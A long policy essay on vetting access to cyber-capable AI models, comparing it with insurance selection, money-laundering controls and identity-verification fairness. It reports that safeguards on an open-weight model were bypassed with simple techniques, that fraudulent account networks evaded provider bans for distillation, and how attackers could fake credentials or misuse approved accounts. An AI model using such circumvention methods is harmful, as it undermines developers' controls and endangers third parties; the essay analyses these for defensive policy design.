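Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié applied several versions of the test to French motor insurance in 2000. In one, they grouped young drivers by yes-or-no traits that the insurer could see, and found no link within the groups between having more cover and having had an accident. This may be because new drivers don't yet know how well they drive. Cohen's study of an Israeli insurer found the correlation among experienced drivers but not among beginners. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, later found a positive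 correlation in a French dataset too.

Annuities pay an income for life, so, unlike in life insurance, the customers who live longest cost the insurer most. Amy Finkelstein and James Poterba compared the contracts chosen by customers of a large British insurer with how long those customers lived. People who chose payments that rise over time, which suit a long life, lived longer. People who chose contracts that keep paying their estate after an early death died sooner. The size of the annuity showed no such pattern, so a study of only how much people bought would have missed the selection.

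Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found two effects that cancel out in long-term care insurance. They used a survey that asked older Americans how likely they were to enter a nursing home and then followed them to see who did. The answers predicted who would enter, even after allowing for what insurers could find out, and people who expected to need care were more likely to have the insurance. Yet insured people as a whole were no more likely than others to enter a home, because cautious people also bought the insurance and tended to need less care. *Moral hazard and selection for voluntary deductibles*, which builds on this work, explains that when customers differ in both risk and caution, the correlation between cover and losses can disappear even though customers know things the insurer doesn't. Where caution has the larger effect, the insured are safer than average, which economists call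 *advantageous selection*.

David Cutler and Sarah Reber found an almost textbook spiral at Harvard University. Harvard began contributing the same amount whichever health plan an employee chose, so employees who chose the most generous plan had to pay all of its extra cost. Younger employees, who are usually cheaper to cover, left that plan. Its premium rose, more people left, and the plan soon closed.

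Some groups never get an offer at any price. Someone who has had a stroke can't buy long-term care insurance, for example, and an estimate that Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, cites put the share of 65-year-olds shut out of this market at 12–23%. Insurers could in principle charge them more. Hendren's explanation is that people in these groups know too much about their own risk. Suppose their chances of a claim range evenly from 0% to 100%, each person knows their own, and everyone values a dollar after a loss one and a half times as much as a dollar without one:

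| Price of $100 of cover | Who buys | Average cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | People with at least a 50% chance of a claim | $75 |
| $86 | People with at least an 80% chance | $90 |
| $93 | People with at least a 90% chance | $95 |

The insurer would lose money at any price, so it refuses the whole group, even though nearly everyone in it would pay more than their own expected loss. Hendren tested this using people's own estimates of their risk in long-term care, disability and life insurance. In all three markets, people whom insurers would reject had more private information than people who could buy cover, enough to explain why insurers made them no offers.

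OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their higher cyber tiers largely to organisations, perhaps for a similar reason. This can make sense even if individuals are no more malicious than companies, as long as developers can find out less about them. If that is the reason, better evidence about individuals could let developers admit some of them to those tiers, even if they are no less dangerous than before.

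Cohen and Siegelman conclude that selection exists in some markets and not in others, and that policymakers should study each market instead of relying on the general theory. The theory supports opposite predictions for AI access. An attacker knows their own intentions far better than a new driver knows their own skill, which makes adverse selection more likely. But people willing to register a hardware key and keep their certificates current are probably cautious, and their accounts may be harder to steal. An approved group could therefore contain a larger share of attackers and a smaller share of careless users.

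Advantageous selection also weakens the case for making everyone take part. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, notes that where such selection predominates, compulsory insurance may mainly transfer money from cautious people to overconfident ones.

A developer could learn part of the answer by imposing a check on a random half of its applicants. It would soon know how many honest people give up because of the check, but it would learn almost nothing about deterrence. With ten attackers in all, it would expect five in the unchecked half and four or five in the checked half, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

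### When adverse selection helps

Guy Thomas, an actuary, argues that insurance can work better with some adverse selection. He judges a market by its *loss coverage*, the share of a population's expected losses that insurance pays for. Thomas (2017), in *Insurance and adverse selection*, imagines ten people, each facing a possible loss of one unit. Eight have a 1% chance of losing it and two have a 4% chance. With risk-based prices, half of each group buys cover. With a single price, more high-risk people buy and fewer low-risk people do. *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* adds a third case, in which the last low-risk customer leaves as well:

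| | Low-risk buyers | High-risk buyers | Average premium | Loss coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based prices | 4 | 1 | 0.016 | 50% |
| One price, some adverse selection | 1 | 2 | 0.030 | 56% |
| One price, too much adverse selection | 0 | 1 | 0.040 | 25% |

In the second case, fewer people have insurance and they pay more for it, but it covers more of the losses because the people who buy it are the most likely to need it. Which case a real market resembles depends on how strongly each group reacts to price. An economist would object that loss coverage ignores how much each person values protection, including the low-risk people who now go without. Thomas prefers loss coverage because anyone can measure it, unlike the value people place on protection.

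Thomas's policy proposals include possible bans on pricing by HIV status, genetic tests and gender. *Book Review* (2018), in an actuarial journal, calls his recommendations important but expects many readers to find them controversial. The proposals are easier to accept if adverse selection is usually mild, and the studies Thomas reviews in *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification* suggest that it is often hard to observe.

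The argument doesn't carry over directly to AI. In Thomas's example, a shift towards high-risk people helps because they are the ones who need insurance. In an access programme, the people most likely to misuse the capabilities include attackers, and serving more of them has no benefit. But some applicants, such as a small hospital without a security team, only look risky. A developer that judged its programme only by how few approved users were malicious would refuse them, however much they needed help. Following Thomas, it could also measure how much of the need for defence the programme meets.

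### Where refused users go

If one developer refuses an attacker, the attacker can try another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on a cybersecurity index run by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and each approves 10% of attackers and refuses 20% of honest applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 27% chance that at least one will approve an attacker who applies to all three, while all three would refuse fewer than 1% of honest applicants. In practice, developers ask for similar documents, so if one refuses a self-taught researcher, the others probably will too.

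Competition also gives developers a reason to relax their checks. Honest customers prefer services that are less demanding, and an extra attacker mostly harms third parties.

People can use open-weight models without applying for access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused no offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has some safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed them 64–100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this comparison, but SaferAI's results for the earlier model are consistent with theirs.

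Price is no obstacle to switching to an open-weight model either. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares what different models cost to run in a long simulated attack on a company network. A run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, though the cheaper models didn't always get as far.

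Honest users can also switch to open-weight models, some for good reasons. A tester bound by client confidentiality, for example, can run one privately without sending data to anyone. But defenders who switch because they were refused access have to work with a weaker tool, and developers can no longer notice the attackers they refused once those attackers switch.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. His main example is a hacker of limited skill who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. This argument is persuasive for everyday hacking, which no longer needs the best models, but it applies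 less to attacks that only the newest models can carry out.

The same newsletter contains evidence that moving elsewhere takes work. Since 2024, an international police operation has repeatedly shut down services that supply criminals with malware. Customers moved to a program called Rhadamanthys, then had to find alternatives when police disrupted that too. Several services came back within three to six months, but the security firm Proofpoint found that criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods. Switching to another AI model is probably easier, since it may require little more than changing which model a program calls.

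### How long a gate is worth having

A gate matters most while attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere, so its useful life depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Estimates from the second half of 2026 differ:

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
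| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and in April GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 165. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

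*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched its score on a general index. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had only just reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1, which put it 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, matched the older Fable 5.

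The estimates of three months and of six or seven differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI also made its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, so the cyber lag may have shrunk since. AISI had found the lag narrowing from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and only 4–6 on public ones, which developers can more easily train for.

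Suppose a gate prevents $10 million of damage a month until an open-weight model catches up, and costs honest users $2 million a month for as long as the gate stays in place.

| Lag | Net benefit if the gate ends when the open model catches up | Net benefit if it stays for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $24 million | $6 million |
| 6 months | $48 million | $36 million |

A shorter lag before an open model arrives reduces the gate's benefit and increases the harm of keeping it too long. Once the open model is available, the gate still burdens defenders but stops only attackers who can't or won't switch. This favours restrictions that move with the frontier, and developers already do some of this. OpenAI reduces refusals for lower-tier users on its older models but not on its newest ones. Anthropic kept blocking some activities in Fable 5, including finding flaws that other widely available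 models can't find.

The table also depends on the assumption that the gate prevents damage instead of postponing it. A delay of three or six months achieves little if attackers can do just as much harm afterwards, so its lasting value depends on defenders using what AISI calls "preparation time". Defenders used some of this time when Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. According to Fasano and colleagues, those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models became openly available about five months later.

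But slow patching can use up much of a head start. If a hospital takes four months to install a patch, a six-month head start leaves two months to find the flaw and write the fix. A three-month head start is too short even if the fix is ready on the first day.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If patches reveal the flaws, attackers can use an older model even if it is worse than the newest one at finding them. Defenders' head start is therefore less useful than the lag between models suggests, unless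 software makers can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

Developers can't use any of the cyber estimates to decide how long to keep a gate on biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. A few months' delay is also worth less in biology if nobody can use the time to build defences. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* concedes that its passport checks and audits do nothing about open-weight models, and suggests that models that make bioweapons much easier to build should not be released openly until defences are strong enough. Without a restraint like this, even a perfect gate on a closed model would protect people only until an open model caught up.

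## Whether determined attackers can get past the checks

Even while no open-weight model matches a closed one, an attacker can get past the checks on the closed model in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

An attacker may win approval under a false identity or through a company set up for the purpose. Someone may also use an approved person's account, either by stealing it or because the owner has sold or lent access. Hardware keys make theft harder, but they can't stop an owner who shares willingly. Or an approved person may turn to misuse later, for money, under pressure or out of anger at an employer. Every document in that person's file may be genuine, in which case stricter vetting would have found nothing and the developer can detect the misuse only from the account's behaviour.

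### When applicants know the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when people know how they will be judged. Its first example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do better. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books, and the number of books then predicts much less. In the paper's model, one side publishes a rule for accepting people. Each person can then change what the rule measures, and does so if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes.

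A developer might score each applicant's public record of security work from 0 to 100, hoping to admit the people whose honest score is above 50. Say that access is worth $1,000 to everyone and that faking one extra point costs $50. Anyone can then profitably add almost 20 points:

| Published pass mark | Who gets in | What applicants with honest scores above 50 spend on faking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Everyone with an honest score above 30 | Nothing |
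| 70 | Everyone with an honest score above 50 | Up to almost $1,000 each |

Raising the pass mark to 70 restores the intended sorting, but it forces some honest researchers to pad their records. Hardt and colleagues prove that a rule that anticipates gaming can come very close to the best achievable accuracy under a broad class of assumptions about how hard gaming is, including the one used here. Their method also beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when spammers did only a little gaming.

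However, acceptance is worth the same to everyone in this model. An attacker who expects to make $100,000 could afford 2,000 faked points, so demanding more proof from everyone fails for the same reason an entrance fee does. A developer needs signals that cost far more to fake than to earn, or that an attacker can't change without giving up the attack. Spammers can easily reword a message, for example, but it no longer serves its purpose if they remove the link to their malicious software. Someone using an AI model for an attack must likewise ask for something that helps the attack, although they can disguise the request by splitting up the task.

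A developer can also keep its rule secret, as OpenAI does with the checks behind its identity verification. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from who gets accepted. An attacker with a thousand accounts can learn a lot about the rule from which ones pass. Secrecy may therefore confuse an honest applicant with one account, such as a self-taught researcher, for longer than it confuses the attacker.

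### Certificates, company records and public work

Some signals improve the people who pursue them. A driver who takes a safety course only for the discount may still drive more safely afterwards, so the insurer benefits anyway. A certificate in penetration testing is good evidence of skill but much weaker evidence of intent. The study and the exam put off casual impostors, but they also make an attacker who passes honestly more capable.

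Anthropic's rule that a small firm's registration must be at least a year old stops someone who decides today to launch an attack next month, but a patient group need do little more than wait. The rule also depends on the company register being reliable. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) points out that Britain's register of company owners required no proof of identity and listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". Britain has since begun to verify the identities of directors and owners.

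A public history of finding and reporting flaws is harder to fake, because other people have to confirm each flaw. It also does some good whatever the applicant's motives, since software makers can fix the flaws reported. But AI is making such a history easier to build. Anthropic now lets every user of Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, so a recent credit for finding one is probably weaker evidence about a person than an old credit. The developer can check a client's contract by asking the client whether it is real.

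### False answers on insurance applications

Insurers accept much of what applicants tell them without checking, partly because they can check later. If a false answer affected the decision to offer cover, an insurer can often *rescind* the policy (treat it as though it had never existed) and refuse to pay. American life insurers usually have two years to do this.

A 2022 cyber insurance case involved much the same promise that Anthropic asks organisations to make about how their staff log in. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, had told its insurer, Travelers, that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company had used it only to protect its firewall, and asked a federal court to rescind the policy. The company agreed to give up the policy.

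The threat of rescission deters lying only if insurers catch enough of the lies. In the town of 1,000 drivers, a reckless driver who passes as careful pays $500 instead of $2,000. That driver has a 20% chance of a $10,000 crash, so lying saves money on average unless the insurer exposes at least 75% of such lies when drivers file claims.

A dishonest driver has to file a claim to get money from an insurer, which can then investigate and refuse to pay. AI developers have no equivalent step, because an attacker benefits as soon as the model produces a working exploit. The developer can close the account but can't take the exploit back, so it has to do more of its checking before granting access.

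### What banking's identity checks have achieved

Banking has a longer record with identity checks, and researchers have tested some of them directly. A shell company does no real business but can own property and hold a bank account, which makes it useful for hiding money. Under the rules of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, it should be possible to trace such a company to its real owner.

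In 2010 and 2011, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether the firms that set up these companies followed the rules. They emailed almost 3,800 firms, posing as 21 fictitious consultants, and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need to provide. Some of the consultants looked harmless, while others showed signs of being corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. In *Global Shell Games*, Sharman (2014) compares the design to a drug trial. The researchers assigned the profiles at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the profiles.

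Of 7,146 approaches, 2,781 received a reply, and in 22% of the replies the firm required no identification. Even if every refusal and unanswered email counts as a success for the rules, a customer had to try about 11 firms on average to find one that would sell an untraceable company. At that rate, someone who wrote to 30 firms would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one. Firms in offshore tax havens were stricter, and finding a seller there took more than 25 attempts on average, compared with about 10 in the wealthy countries of the OECD.

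The risk profiles made surprisingly little difference. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, gives the results for firms outside the United States:

| Customer's profile | No identification required | Uncertified identification | Certified identification | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Possible corruption | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
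| Possible terrorism | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

The apparently corrupt customer was as likely as the low-risk one to be offered a company without showing identification. Signs of terrorism put firms off, but only enough to raise the average number of attempts needed from about 11.5 to 18.5.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of stricter laws, and 10% of approaches produced an offer without identification, up from 8.7%. Findley and colleagues caution that the difference is small and that the pool of firms had changed, but they found no sign of improvement. The team also asked roughly 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to open accounts for shell companies. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that the customer's risk again made almost no difference overall. When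 banks saw signs of secrecy or terrorism, they tended to accept or reject the customer outright instead of checking more closely.

An attacker looking for a frontier AI model has far fewer companies to try. But there are more places to apply if developers let other institutions vouch for users, as Feldman and colleagues propose for biology. If 1,000 institutions can vouch for people and 1% do so carelessly, an attacker could get in through any of those ten. Google's Fairwind Program has a milder form of this risk, since its partners decide which of their staff get access.

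### How much criminal money the controls stop

The shell-company experiments measure whether firms follow the rules, not whether the rules reduce crime. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that the worldwide controls have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying sums of about $3 billion intercepted each year out of $3 trillion, at a cost of more than $300 billion to banks and other businesses.

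Pol himself warns that the data are poorly validated. *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* finds no credible estimate of the total amount laundered, so any percentage of it is doubtful. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, cite estimates from 0.1% to 1.1%, and even the highest would mean that criminals keep almost 99% of the money.

Fracassi and colleagues raise the stronger objection that the share intercepted leaves out crimes the controls deterred. They looked for deterrence by comparing countries that FATF evaluated with others, because FATF sets its evaluation schedule in advance and countries tighten their controls mostly around evaluations. Detected money laundering cases rose by 31% in evaluated countries relative to the others. Drug trafficking, human trafficking and fraud showed no measurable change over four years, though the crime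 data are too noisy to rule one out.

The case for deterrence remains unproven. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, observes that official evaluations count reports, prosecutions and confiscations but assume that prevention works. An AI developer that publishes the number of accounts it has banned has the same problem, because that number leaves out both the attackers who gave up and those nobody noticed.

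### Whom to watch

A developer without enough staff to review every account might focus on the group with the most misuse. Bernard Harcourt, a legal scholar, argues in *Against Prediction* (2007) that when police target a group this way, total crime can increase even if their prediction is correct. Officers who spend more time on one group spend less on everyone else, who then have less reason to fear being caught. If the targeted group responds less to enforcement than other people do, crime can rise more outside the group than it falls within it.

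Imagine a developer that can audit 1,000 accounts a month. It has 10,000 independent researchers and 90,000 company employees as users, and the independents are twice as likely to misuse their access. At first it audits both groups at the same rate. Then it gives half of the audits to the independents, who barely react, while the employees notice that audits have become rarer:

| | Same audit rate for both groups | Half of the audits for independents |
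|---|---|---|
| Independents who misuse access | 20 | 18 |
| Employees who misuse access | 90 | 108 |
| Total | 110 | 126 |
| Average number caught by audits | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The audits now catch more people, so the change looks like a success, but misuse has risen by 15%.

Whether this happens in practice depends on how strongly each group responds. Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, accepts the proof but notes that nobody knows the real figures for policing. Moskos, another reviewer, finds the argument more intriguing as theory than as practice. The argument also doesn't make information about risk useless, because a developer that knew how both groups respond could always choose the equal rate if nothing else worked better.

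The condition is plausible for AI, though, because attackers beyond the reach of the police have less to fear from an audit than employees do. A developer that assigns all its reviewers to suspicious outsiders may therefore weaken the main restraint on approved people who are tempted to misuse their access. Auditing some trusted accounts at random would preserve that restraint.

### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

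Attackers can deceive providers on a large scale. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities this way. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although it doesn't sell access to Claude in China. None of the three had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. According to Just Security, OpenAI has told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees also got around OpenAI's restrictions.

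The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily send. Many individual requests also looked harmless. The pattern became clear across hundreds of accounts, so a risk score that judged each account separately could have missed most of them.

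Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification for all three. Easier access for security researchers evidently also attracts people who pretend to be researchers.

The three companies wanted huge numbers of answers about coding and reasoning. Someone who wants a single exploit might need only one account, but that account would have to be in a tier where Anthropic now asks for much stronger proof. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that bans and light checks don't stop a well-funded organisation, but we can't infer much from them about the vetting for the higher cyber tiers.

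### Cost, delay and a trail

Supporters of checks reply that they can be worth having even if determined people get past them, because they make an attack more expensive, slow it down and leave a record. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) makes this argument about money laundering. Accounts seized in six Dutch police investigations showed that moving drug money to Colombia as cash cost 10–15% of its value, while a bank transfer would have cost around 0.5%. The controls therefore raised the traffickers' costs without confiscating anything.

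Six operations that the police caught may not be typical. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) finds no evidence that laundering has become harder or more expensive overall, but it does find that the system helps the police build cases. In the United States, banks' reports of suspicious transactions often add details or corroboration to investigations of drug traffickers and people smugglers, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025).

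Raising the price of fraudulent accounts hurts attackers who need many accounts much more than those who need one. If a stricter check added $50 per account, replacing all 24,000 accounts would cost an extra $1.2 million, while someone who needed a single account would probably pay the extra $50.

Delay works best against people who act on impulse or have little skill, since they may lose interest during a two-week review. Delay helps against a patient group only if defenders use the time well.

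A trail deters people who can be arrested or dismissed, including approved users tempted to misuse their access. It can also help end a campaign already under way. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and detected MiniMax's copying before MiniMax released the model it was training. But a trail may lead to someone whose identity the attacker used, or to a country that won't prosecute.

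A state agency with money, time and genuine-looking institutions can probably get past all of these checks. A developer facing such an attacker has to rely more on monitoring and on limits that apply even to approved users, such as the filters that OpenAI never removes. These limits matter most in biology, where a record of who asked for help with a pathogen would be useful only after people had begun to fall ill.

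## Whether scoring treats groups fairly

Many honest people can't produce the documents a developer asks for, while a state agency can produce almost any of them. OpenAI offers Daybreak only in some regions, and people elsewhere can't get approval, however good their record. Individuals also need a paid plan. Anthropic likewise excludes users of its free plan, and it asks individuals for a phone with a camera and a valid physical ID, which a refugee whose passport has expired may not have.

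Both companies largely reserve their higher tiers for organisations, so independent researchers, even well-known ones, usually cannot reach them on their own.

Small firms can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but they have to provide more evidence than established firms. An established firm needs only one recognised mark, such as accreditation under CHECK, a British government scheme, or FedRAMP, an American one. A good firm in Nairobi has had less reason to acquire either. It can instead use a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw, which people anywhere can earn. Without one, it has to provide the longer list of evidence required of smaller firms. Wybitul wants developers to work with regional authorities where the right certificates aren't available.

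A requirement can affect countries differently without mentioning any of them. Suppose half of the honest testers in one country hold a recognised certificate, but only a tenth do in another. A developer that requires the certificate will refuse 50% of honest testers in the first country and 90% in the second, even if neither country has any malicious testers.

The rules show who faces more obstacles, but not how many people each obstacle stops. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish approval rates by country, sex, race or type of applicant. Approval rates would also leave out people who never applied. If 1,000 independent researchers need access, 100 apply and 80 succeed, the approval rate is 80%, but only 8% of those who need access get it. Firms with the same approval rate could get access far more often if nearly all of those that need it applied.

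### Errors in matching faces

Better evidence exists for one step, the identity check. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, tested five products that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. The 3,991 participants, recruited across the United States, used their own phones. The researchers gave the products code names:

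| Product | Genuine users rejected | Groups that differed measurably from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders did better |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black users and those with the darkest skin did worse |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

Even with the best product, about 1,050 of every 10,000 honest applicants would fail. Marmot passed the test because every group's rejection rate fell between 6% and 15%. That range is wide enough to allow a large gap, so "None" in the last column doesn't mean that the groups did equally well. Only 576 participants were in the darkest-skinned category, and three other products came close to the limit for that group. The study also left out people who gave up partway through, who may have found the technology hardest to use.

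Airport checks show much smaller gaps. In a US government evaluation of airport security, face matching succeeded for more than 99% of volunteers overall and 98% of Black volunteers, the lowest rate of any group, according to Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* reports differences of up to 2–3% by skin tone, race or age for some border uses, with no group below 97%. But airports control the camera and lighting, while a developer checking people at home depends on the phone and room they have, and home checks generally do worse. In another US government test, only 5% of more than 3,000 combinations of remote systems verified at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud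 reduction plans*.

The two kinds of face-matching error have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running set of measurements by the US standards agency, attributes failures to recognise the same person largely to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. Better cameras and instructions can reduce these failures. Mistaking one person for another happens even with excellent photographs, and its rate can differ between groups because the system's training data included too few faces from some of them.

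False matches mostly help impostors. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* covers a US government test of 16 systems. On the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. The higher rate is the relevant one because a thief can choose to steal a passport from someone similar.

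False matches can also hurt honest people if a developer compares each new applicant with a list of banned users. Suppose the list has 10,000 people and the system makes one false match per million comparisons. About 1% of honest applicants will match somebody. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one system falsely matched Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces 2 to 2.5 times as often as average. That test used synthetic faces on video rather than selfies, but a gap of that size would mean wrongly matching up to 2.5% of honest applicants in those groups. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to check for people on a list of suspected shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that regulators barred the chain from using face recognition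 in its stores for five years, and noted more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

The document check can fail too. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a test of seven products, none of which was robust. The genuine documents came from Maryland and California, so the results are little evidence of how such products handle a Kenyan passport.

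How much a failed check harms someone depends on whether they can pass on a retry or appeal the result. If failures were independent, a second attempt would cut Marmot's 10.5% failure rate to about 1%. But someone with an old phone or an unusual document will probably fail again for the same reason, and OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the result.

### Three standards that can conflict

Fatima and colleagues judged fairness by one measure, how often each product rejected genuine users. Other measures can give a different verdict on the same system. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several, three of which apply directly to a user risk score:

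- *Equal approval rates*: the developer approves the same share of each group.
- *Equal error rates*: the score wrongly flags the same share of harmless people in each group and misses the same share of attackers.
- *Equal meaning*: a flagged person is equally likely to be an attacker whichever group they belong to. In other words, precision is the same in every group.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely American defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups. Both were right about the figures, but Chouldechova proved that an imperfect score can't satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend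 at different rates. In the records of 6,150 defendants from one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the base rate of attackers in a group. The score flags a share p × recall of the group correctly. For each attacker it flags, it also flags (1 − precision) / precision harmless people. Dividing the flagged harmless people by all the harmless people, who make up 1 − p of the group, gives

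false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

If precision and recall are the same in two groups and p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. Take two groups of 100,000 users, with a precision of 10% and a recall of 80% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Attackers | 100 | 200 |
| Attackers flagged | 80 | 160 |
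| Harmless users flagged | 720 | 1,440 |
| False positive rate | 0.7% | 1.4% |

An honest member of group B is twice as likely to be flagged as an honest member of group A. The developer could lower B's false positive rate to 0.7%, matching A's, in two ways. With a more accurate test for B, it could still catch 80% of B's attackers, but a flagged user would then have an 18% chance of being malicious in B and a 10% chance in A. Alternatively, it could keep that chance at 10% in both groups and flag fewer people in B, but it would then catch only 40% of B's attackers. Approval rates also differ in the original example, since the score flags 0.8% of A and 1.6% of B.

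A developer has to choose between the two kinds of fairness unless the score is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Insurers have usually preferred equal meaning, where a given score implies the same risk in every group, because actuarial fairness requires that people who pay the same premium have the same expected loss. There is also a practical argument for equal meaning in AI access, since a reviewer should be able to treat identical scores alike.

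But developers can hardly compare precision between groups, because they catch too few attackers. They can compare false positive rates, since attackers are so rare that the share of a group that gets flagged is very nearly its false positive rate. That also makes equal approval rates and equal false positive rates almost the same standard. A developer that knows which group its users belong to could already look for a gap in false positive rates without identifying any attackers. It makes sense to start there, because honest people bear nearly all the burden of being flagged.

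A gap in how often a developer flags different groups would not by itself show whether the scoring is fair. A developer that flags users of one nationality three times as often as others might answer that they misuse access three times as often. Nobody knows the rate of misuse in any such group, and a developer's own detections are poor evidence because they depend on where it looks. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users misuses access in each of two groups of 10,000, and the developer audits 1,000 accounts in the first group and 2,000 in the second. On average, it finds one case in the first and two in the second. If it concludes that the second group is twice as dangerous and audits it even more, the next figures will seem to confirm this.

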